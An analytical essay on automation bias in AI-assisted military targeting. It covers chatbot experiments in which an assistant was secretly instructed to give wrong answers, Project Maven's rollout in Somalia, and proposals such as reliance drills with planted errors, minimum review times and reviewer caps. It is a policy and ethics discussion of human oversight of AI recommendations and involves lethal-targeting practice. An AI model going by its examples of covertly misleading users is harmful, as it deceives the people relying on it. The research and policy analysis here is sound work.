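Language models now draft briefs and rank targets, so experiments with chatbots are closer to some military work than experiments with labels on a video. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school, reports three chatbot experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A classic example asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but most people think of ten.

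Some participants worked on puzzles alone. Others could consult an AI assistant, and did so on more than half the trials. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people working alone, those with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

The fall of 15 points understates how often people followed wrong answers, because many would have missed the puzzle anyway and many never consulted the assistant. If 50 out of 100 people would have solved a puzzle alone, a fall of 15 points means that 15 people missed a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. The share of users who accepted a wrong answer was much larger. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, reports that it was about three quarters.

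Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer without working out one's own. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. Using the AI assistant also made participants more confident, even after it had given them a wrong answer. A headquarters that treats an officer's confidence as a sign of careful checking could therefore be badly misled.

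In the second experiment the researchers put participants under time pressure, and in the third they paid for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they were right. The effect persisted in both, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. It was larger among people who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

These results can't be applied directly to officers. The test uses puzzles that people tend to get wrong by answering too quickly, so it may exaggerate how readily they accept wrong answers in general. A wrong answer to a puzzle about a bat and a ball also harms nobody. But a participant could have found the mistake with a minute of arithmetic, whereas an officer who wants to find out who sleeps in the drying sheds may have to send somebody to look. It would be unwise to count on people to do that if they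 don't do the arithmetic.

### A targeter who stopped asking

The testimony from serving soldiers is thin. Katrina Manson's account for GZERO Media describes a once sceptical artillery targeter who came to click "accept, accept, accept". This fits the finding about steadily accurate systems, since a sceptic who keeps seeing good recommendations has less reason to open the file.

But this is one man's experience, retold by a journalist, and nobody has said how many of the recommendations were wrong or what he knew about the system's record. Manson claims more broadly that the work now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check. If so, his behaviour was more a result of the pace than a personal failing.

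### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

If people in targeting cells often followed wrong recommendations, the deaths might show up in the record of a whole campaign. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis published by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked for a change in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years with drone strikes and special forces. Manson reported that Maven's AI reached the Baledogle air base there in December 2017.

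The design is a simple comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the third row adds a calculation:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
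| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to a higher average.

The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about 9) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but with numbers this small, the increase could easily be due to chance. The counts are also hard to establish. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, based on American confirmation or on local reports that its researchers grade as fair. The US military has confirmed 5. The new analysis finds at least 104 in four years, so it must use wider criteria or newer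 records.

Even a large and certain increase would not show that AI caused it, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the Obama-era requirement of near certainty. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm per strike without any contribution from software.

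US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. Officials attributed the increase to Somali forces, which they said had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). That may be partly true, but a command accused of killing civilians has an obvious interest in saying so.

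The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI. With that information, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. They could also compare Somalia with a campaign where the rules changed but the military did not use Maven. The analysis has neither comparison, and it acknowledges that it is currently close to impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

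Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without anyone relying on it too much. Its purpose was to find more targets faster. If it did, and each strike was as dangerous as before, more civilians would have died even if the analysts had checked every recommendation properly. We can therefore learn very little about automation bias from the Somalia figures. They do count against the claim that AI made the campaign safer, because Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm.

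Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is better known. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

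If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody then had to judge that the people in it were a threat. A correct detection can make that judgment seem better supported than it is, especially when the software has found something everyone else missed. The public record doesn't show whether the commander reasoned this way or had other grounds.

### How far reliance is predictable

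The experiments support the prediction that some members of a large staff will accept wrong advice they could have caught. Nobody can predict from this evidence whether a particular officer will accept a particular wrong recommendation. Even in the Wharton results, many people didn't consult the AI or overruled it.

The share of wrong recommendations that people accept varies widely. It was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for comparable civilians in the West Point experiment, and perhaps three quarters for people who had asked a chatbot. Among the Australian trainees, the effect of wrong labels was too small to detect. If 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, staff would accept 4 of them at the cadets' rate and about 38 at the chatbot users' rate.

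People resisted wrong advice best when they could watch the scene themselves and had heard that the labels might be wrong. They did worse with aircraft they found hard to identify, and worst when a chatbot offered an answer before they had worked out their own. These conditions may explain the different results, but the tasks and participants varied too much to be sure. If so, a commander with a one-page brief is probably more like the chatbot users than the Australian gunners.

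Unlike people solving puzzles online, officers have training, colleagues to question and a much stronger reason to be careful. The cadets' results suggest that something in a military education may help, though not that it makes officers immune. None of these experiments tested serving targeting staff or commanders, so how often they follow machine advice is unknown.

It is easier to predict when staff will miss more of a system's mistakes than to predict how many they will miss. Other things being equal, they will probably miss more if the system is usually right, if they see its answer before forming their own, and if they rarely learn how its recommendations turned out. Those conditions are common in a busy headquarters. A general who puts such a system there can foresee that staff will approve some wrong recommendations, even without knowing how many or who will approve them.

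## Whether unavoidable reliance must be made reasonable

A general who can foresee that staff will approve some wrong recommendations may have a duty to do something about it. The argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. Commanders who receive recommendations at speed will follow most of them without verifying them.
2. Orders and training cannot prevent this while the force uses the system for the speed it offers.
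3. Those who field a system answer for its foreseeable use as well as for the use they prescribe.
4. Relying on a recommendation without good grounds wrongs the people it endangers.

Those who field the system must therefore make foreseeable reliance on it reasonable, or else restrict or withhold it. This is a reconstruction, since different authors defend different premises and none of them states the whole argument.

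The reliance is unavoidable for the force as a whole, though perhaps not for any one officer. Most drivers on a wide, straight road will exceed the speed limit, even though each could slow down. The engineers who design the road can predict this and have to plan for it.

### Whether commanders could check

An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, starts from the pace of the war with Iran, where a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. Existing review procedures were not designed for that pace. The figure exaggerates the time pressure, because it assumes that one person makes every decision in turn and nobody prepared the files beforehand. Ten commanders sharing the work would have about 14 minutes for each target.

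Still, the calculation shows that the first premise doesn't depend only on psychology. If a proper check takes an hour and only 14 minutes are available, even a perfectly calibrated commander must either rely on the recommendation without verifying it or refuse it. A headquarters that bought the system for its speed is unlikely to want many refusals.

Some users are well calibrated, and the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians did. But even when most users are careful, a few others can make most of the mistakes. Suppose 20 officers each see 100 wrong recommendations. Eighteen of them approve 5 each, for a total of 90, and the other two approve 80 each, for a total of 160. Those two account for 64 percent of the mistakes. Moving them to other work would help, but the headquarters can't identify them without testing everyone.

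In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University write that by the time a person has to approve a strike, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave few options. If people have to approve every step, the force loses the speed it wanted. So an order to check everything either slows the system down or isn't followed.

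Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. However, Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants were less biased when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The claim that automation bias cannot be prevented is therefore too strong, but the argument works just as well if the bias cannot be reliably prevented.

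A better objection is that a force doesn't have to use all the time it saves for extra strikes. If software finds in ten minutes what analysts used to find in a week, they could spend part of that week checking the results. Central Command's spokesman described its use of AI in Iran in roughly this way. By contrast, the British army presented its prototype Asgard system as a way of doubling its lethality by cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva.

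Unverified reliance is therefore unavoidable only after somebody has decided how fast the force will work. This weakens the second premise but strengthens the case against those in charge, because they could have decided otherwise.

### Responsibility for foreseeable use

Annett and Giordano hold that command responsibility extends beyond single decisions to the architecture that produces them. Human Rights Watch makes a similar point about law: a party that shortens the time for verification by choosing a fast method of warfare can't then cite the lack of time as its excuse. Civilian regulation contains the same idea. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which providers have to design high-risk systems with an awareness that people tend to over-rely on them. (The Act exempts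 military systems.)

The argument that unavoidable reliance must be made reasonable also applies to human staffs, though one objection is that commanders depended on staff work long before AI and nobody concluded that armies had to redesign or disband their staffs. A general in 1944 who gave one exhausted captain 300 target files to review by morning would also have been answerable for the mistakes that got through. The problem was smaller then because people had to write the files. If a file took six hours to write and one hour to check, six writers kept one checker busy, so the number of proposals couldn't grow without more staff. Software can propose hundreds of targets in minutes, but checking each one properly takes as long as before.

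The argument also does not excuse commanders who stop thinking. If Colonel Moss's superiors could predict that he would approve anything with a green label, they may be at fault too, but Moss is no less to blame. Similarly, a thief who steals from an open till in a crowded market is just as guilty even though the shopkeeper should have expected the theft.

How much blame the commander deserves depends on what he could have done. If he had 20 minutes and the trial report in his inbox, he has no good excuse. If he had 86 seconds, no trial report and a superior who reprimanded officers for refusing, most of the blame belongs further up the chain of command. There is also a practical reason to keep holding commanders responsible, since Skitka's result suggests that officers may check less if they expect somebody else to answer for their mistakes.

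### Who is wronged

Human Rights Watch comes closest to the fourth premise. It argues that if attackers cannot anticipate what a system will do, using it against people cannot satisfy the law, even if a particular use harms no civilians.

The moral version is harder to defend for a single strike. When Moss approved the strike on the brickworks, the rockets were there and nobody else was, so it is hard to name anyone he wronged. A drunk driver who gets home safely raises the same difficulty. Some philosophers think he wronged the pedestrians he passed, while others think he behaved badly but wronged nobody.

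The argument can avoid this dispute because it concerns a decision to field a system that will make thousands of recommendations. If a fifth of those are wrong and officers approve them all, some people will die on poor grounds. When the force adopts the system, nobody knows who they will be. Everyone the software will examine therefore has a reason to demand good grounds.

The people the rockets are hitting have a claim as well. If the software is withheld, another process replaces it, and that process also makes mistakes. Before the 2021 strike in Kabul, for instance, American analysts watching a car by drone mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Switching off a targeting system therefore isn't automatically the cautious choice, because the force may kill more civilians without it. So the argument should conclude that those who field a system must ask whether the people it endangers would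 be safer under the alternative.

### Why better software may not be enough

John Zerilli, the philosopher whom Pfaff cites, also warns that people watch a reliable system less closely. This complicates the obvious way to make reliance reasonable, which is to improve the software until it is nearly always right. He thinks the worst case is a system reliable enough that people get bored watching it, but that still needs supervision.

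Zerilli therefore wants such tools used in high-stakes decisions only if they are much better than people, with some exceptions. This is hard to establish in targeting, because nobody visits most of the sites after the strikes. He also suggests dividing a task so that software does the parts it can do nearly perfectly and people do the rest, without having to monitor the software.

Software could, for instance, compare every proposed target with a list of hospitals, which is tedious for people and easy to test. New Zealand's accident-compensation agency planned a similar division of work. Its program could approve simple claims but had to pass all others to a person, so it could never refuse a claim by itself. The military equivalent would be a program that can remove targets from a list but never add them. But analysts might treat the remaining targets as cleared. Some staff reportedly made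 a similar mistake in the Minab case by expecting Maven to catch old data.

### Withholding the system

Human Rights Watch broadly accepts the premises and would withhold the systems. With Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, it calls for an immediate moratorium on any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would first have to stop using unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights. They would also have to limit the speed and scale of operations to what users can mentally handle, and ensure that people really deliberate about the use of force. Every system would have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

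The best reason for a moratorium is that armies are fielding systems faster than anyone can test them. If a system's first realistic trial is a war, the people under the bombs suffer when it fails. A moratorium would also give armed forces a reason to publish test results, because they would need those results to be allowed to use the systems again.

However, the proposal doesn't define what counts as the basis for a decision. At the brickworks, a vision model first noticed the truck, but an analyst and a patrol might have confirmed it. Read strictly, the moratorium would stop the strike even then, but a loose reading would let every army carry on as before by claiming that its decisions rest on human judgment.

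The demand for explanations is also questionable. On Durán and Formanek's account, a person may rely on a process that nobody can follow if there is good evidence that it works. If "explainable" means that someone can trace how a large model reached its answer, the moratorium could become a permanent ban, even on models that spot children in drone video better than people do.

A narrower moratorium would be easier to defend, such as one on software that nominates people as targets because of whom they call or where they go. Few of the people it screens are fighters, brothers and taxi drivers resemble fighters, and the army often never learns whether it was right. These problems are less serious for a model that finds rocket launchers in open country, and testers can check that model with real launchers.

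The essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot keep their current form of review at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon oversight. The redesign would probably mean trusting the technology more than governments now find comfortable. Whether that greater trust would be reasonable depends on the redesign.

### Limits on task and place

A force can restrict a system to the tasks and places for which it has good test results. A model tested only on launchers in open country, for example, would make no recommendations in towns or about people. This limit follows from the condition that present circumstances resemble those of the test. Maven's reported loss of accuracy in deserts suggests how much a change of place can matter, and Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

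Limits tend to fail when commanders most want an exception. If rockets start coming from the town, somebody will ask to switch the model on there. The boundaries of a language model's task are also unclear. The rules may allow an analyst to ask for a summary of 40 reports, but asking which house appears in them most often is already close to asking for a recommendation.

Annett and Giordano want to build such limits into the software in advance. They picture an autonomous system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, with the commander's intent and the force's policies at the low end because they change slowly, and reactions to local events at the high end because they change quickly. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum so that the system can adapt quickly without departing from its orders.

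The proposal would govern the steps that nobody has time to approve, but no test results support it, and the difficult part is choosing the weights. A rule that forbids strikes within 200 metres of a listed hospital is easy to write into software, but a rule against excessive civilian harm is harder because people first have to decide what is excessive. If they decide badly, the software will repeat their mistake in every strike.

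### Showing the age and source of data

To address errors of omission, the screen could show when somebody last looked at a building and which sensor or informer each claim came from. A line reading "use of building last confirmed nine years ago" might have prompted somebody in the Minab case to look at a newer image. No published trial seems to have tested such displays with targeting staff, so the evidence is mainly that people made mistakes without them.

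The date on a file can mislead, because many databases will record an old file as updated when a clerk only corrects a spelling. The screen therefore has to show when somebody last checked the fact, which requires a separate entry. If most of the files are old, analysts will also see warnings on every page and stop noticing them. It would be safer for the software to block any target whose main facts nobody has confirmed within a set period, and to require a named officer to lift the block.

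### A second system that objects

The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI as a "live red team" to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In its example, a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful, but he is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and his compound is near an important cultural site. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could strike and a policy adviser on whether it should. A red-team program could alert both advisers to the talks and the cultural site, and the commander would see its disagreement with the recommendation as well as the recommendation's score.

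That would help most if the objecting program used different data. Two programs that read the same file will both miss the taxi licence that isn't in it. The essay reports no trials of the idea, and false alarms could easily ruin it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program objects to 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones:

| Share of recommendations that are right | Justified objections per 1,000 recommendations | Unjustified objections | Share of objections that are justified |
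|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 99% | 6 | 198 | 3% |

The objecting program is equally good in both rows, but its warnings become much less useful as the first system improves. Officers who have dismissed 30 consecutive false warnings will probably dismiss the next one without reading it. A headquarters can counter this by showing only serious objections, or by requiring each objection to include a fact that someone can check, such as "a school bus stops here at eight".

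### Planted errors

None of these measures shows whether people catch mistakes. Hunter and colleagues propose testing this with reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly makes an AI system give bad advice and records who follows it. The drills are modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees. The investigators first choose what kind of error to plant and assess the risk. Afterward, they check whether the drill caused any harm and debrief the participants. Those who failed get a warning, then a course if they fail again. If many people fail, the investigators change the procedure or remove the AI.

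One definition of over-reliance is trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. The errors in a drill must therefore be ones that the staff could catch with the information they have. If families are in the drying sheds but the file has no trace of them, an analyst who approves the strike hasn't failed the drill. A fair test would give a second group of analysts the same files without the machine's advice and compare the results.

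A few successes prove little. If an officer misses a share *m* of planted errors, the chance of catching all of *n* errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An officer who catches all ten errors in an annual drill may still miss one in four over the long run. A headquarters can estimate the miss rate better by pooling a whole unit's results, but this makes it harder to identify, for example, two careless officers among 20.

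Hunter and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether the drills help. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. They report no results. They warn that people who have been tricked may over-correct and begin to reject good advice. A drill should therefore also count how many correct recommendations the staff refuse.

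Airport scanners already plant errors in live work by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This keeps screeners alert because any bag might be a test, and it may partly solve Zerilli's problem by making mistakes less rare. Hunter and colleagues rule out this method for military command, where drills "must not be conducted in a real-world setting", because a planted target might lead to a real strike. They recommend long sessions in a training environment instead. That is safer, but officers who know they are in training may check more carefully than they do at work.

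### Five seconds and a real check

A legal minimum review time looks simpler. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to defences that shoot down incoming shells or rockets.

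The number comes mostly from studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. They need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. Viteznik bases the upper end on research on combat identification, in which a delay of about ten seconds in updating positions made people noticeably worse at telling friend from foe.

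A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but the naval officer in Viteznik's opening example needs to know whether a radio signal really comes from the boat in a satellite picture. Five seconds would let the officer read the score again, but probably not ask anyone about the signal. Viteznik says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds and that this wasn't enough, though by other accounts the crew had about a minute. She concedes that five seconds would not fix that problem but says it could make a fix possible.

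The table compares her minimum with other review times. The last two are the invented checks used earlier.

| Time per target | What it corresponds to | Work for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Proposed minimum | 1.4 hours |
| 20 seconds | Reported check on Lavender's names | 5.6 hours |
| 86 seconds | One decision after another for 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 5 minutes | Comparing a file with the newest image | 83 hours |
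| 1 hour | A thorough check | 1,000 hours |

One officer could approve 1,000 strikes in a morning under a rule requiring at least five seconds of review for each. The reported checks on Lavender's names lasted four times that minimum, but a thorough check takes 720 times as long.

The proposal makes more sense for a ship's crew facing a fast boat than for a headquarters with a list of buildings. But its default covers attacks that are not urgent, and there is little reason to require only five seconds for those. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents the figure as a minimum that services can raise, but an officer under pressure may treat five seconds as legally sufficient, and could easily wait that long without thinking about the decision.

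The force could set a better minimum review time by running trials to measure how long competent analysts need to catch most of the errors planted in a certain kind of file. Reviewers could still let the time pass without checking anything, so the rule would also have to require a task, such as opening the original clip or writing down an innocent explanation for what it shows.

### Caps on targets per reviewer

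A minimum time implies a maximum number of targets. If a headquarters has *n* reviewers who each work *h* hours, and a check takes *t* minutes, it can properly check at most

60 × *n* × *h* ÷ *t*

targets. Twelve analysts working eight hours, with 20 minutes for each check, can do 288. A cap at that number would make the software wait for the people, and Human Rights Watch's demand that systems stay within users' cognitive capacities points in this direction.

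American rules limit a laboratory technician to examining 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. The limit followed reports in the 1980s that overworked staff were missing cancers. There seems to be no comparable published rule for targeting. The comparison is useful because the technician, like a person reviewing targets, looks at many similar images, most of them harmless, and because the patient cannot know how tired the technician was.

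A headquarters could evade a cap by counting a compound of 12 buildings as one target, or by moving the quick approvals to people who don't officially count as reviewers. It would also have to decide which targets to check first. If it takes those with the highest scores, the software's output still determines where people look. And a cap does little if analysts spend their 20 minutes rereading the phone records that produced the flag.

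### Audits after strikes

Auditors try to establish whether the target was what the file claimed, who was harmed and which check should have caught a mistake. The War on the Rocks essay points out that reviewers of the Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. Doing the same for an AI recommendation requires a record of the data, the model version and everything the commander saw. Without that record, investigators may learn that a strike was wrong but not why anyone approved it.

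Audits should cover a random sample of strikes. If investigators open a file only when journalists or relatives complain, they will miss mistakes in places that journalists can't reach, and they won't be able to give the next commander an error rate. Small samples, like short drills, can miss infrequent mistakes. Even if sixty audited strikes contain no mistakes, the error rate could still be 5 percent.

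Audits come too late for the people killed by the first mistakes, and secrecy or a lack of access to the site can make audits nearly worthless. But unlike drills, they provide evidence about real targets that an enemy was trying to hide.

### Whether anyone is there to do this

All of these measures need people. The United States had begun to hire and train some of them under an August 2022 action plan to reduce civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), reported that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025. The evaluation covered civilian harm in general, and the inspectors finished their fieldwork before the war with Iran.

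Some of the losses directly affect the measures above. In 2023 the army reopened a school for red-team training, partly to help prevent mistaken identifications, but then stopped paying for the instructors. It also stopped funding a database meant to standardise reports of civilian harm, on which audits would have depended. Users had found the database unusable in tests, so money alone would not have made it work.

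The Joint Staff had agreed to standardise the words that describe levels of certainty, but DoD OIG found that it had not defined levels for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a separate, classified DoD OIG advisory from February, concerns the same problem. "Reasonable certainty" may therefore still mean different things in different commands.

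The plan had problems before the present administration. Fourteen components of the department had difficulty hiring and training qualified people, and the committee in charge took until December 2024 to settle which office was responsible for each action. Then, in February 2025, senior officials proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce much of the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices stopped the work anyway. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

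Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered that the department was complying with the law, since it had appointed the required senior official and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed and left the recommendation open.

Critics think the report is too mild. It concludes that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. According to an analysis in Just Security, the findings show that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the centre's former chief of harm assessments had called the report a "whitewash". Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers said in a July letter, quoted in The Intercept (2026), that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable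 to meet its legal duties.

The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the centre once had 40 civilian staff and had trained 212 people from the commands and other agencies. According to a source it quoted, the remaining staff have no view of operations and most of their work goes unused. The Intercept also reported that, on the day the inspector general's report appeared, the American commander in charge of the war with Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

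The Joint Staff says it still gives commands training on cognitive bias and lessons from past strikes, and is exploring red-team courses with the University at Albany. Secret units may also have kept more of this capacity than the public record shows. Joint Special Operations Command, for instance, built its own bias training into mission rehearsals. But there is no public evidence that the department expanded its checks as fast as its use of Maven. Rebuilding those checks would take years, because commands struggled to find qualified people even when they had the money, but an order would be enough to limit recommendations to the number the remaining staff can check.
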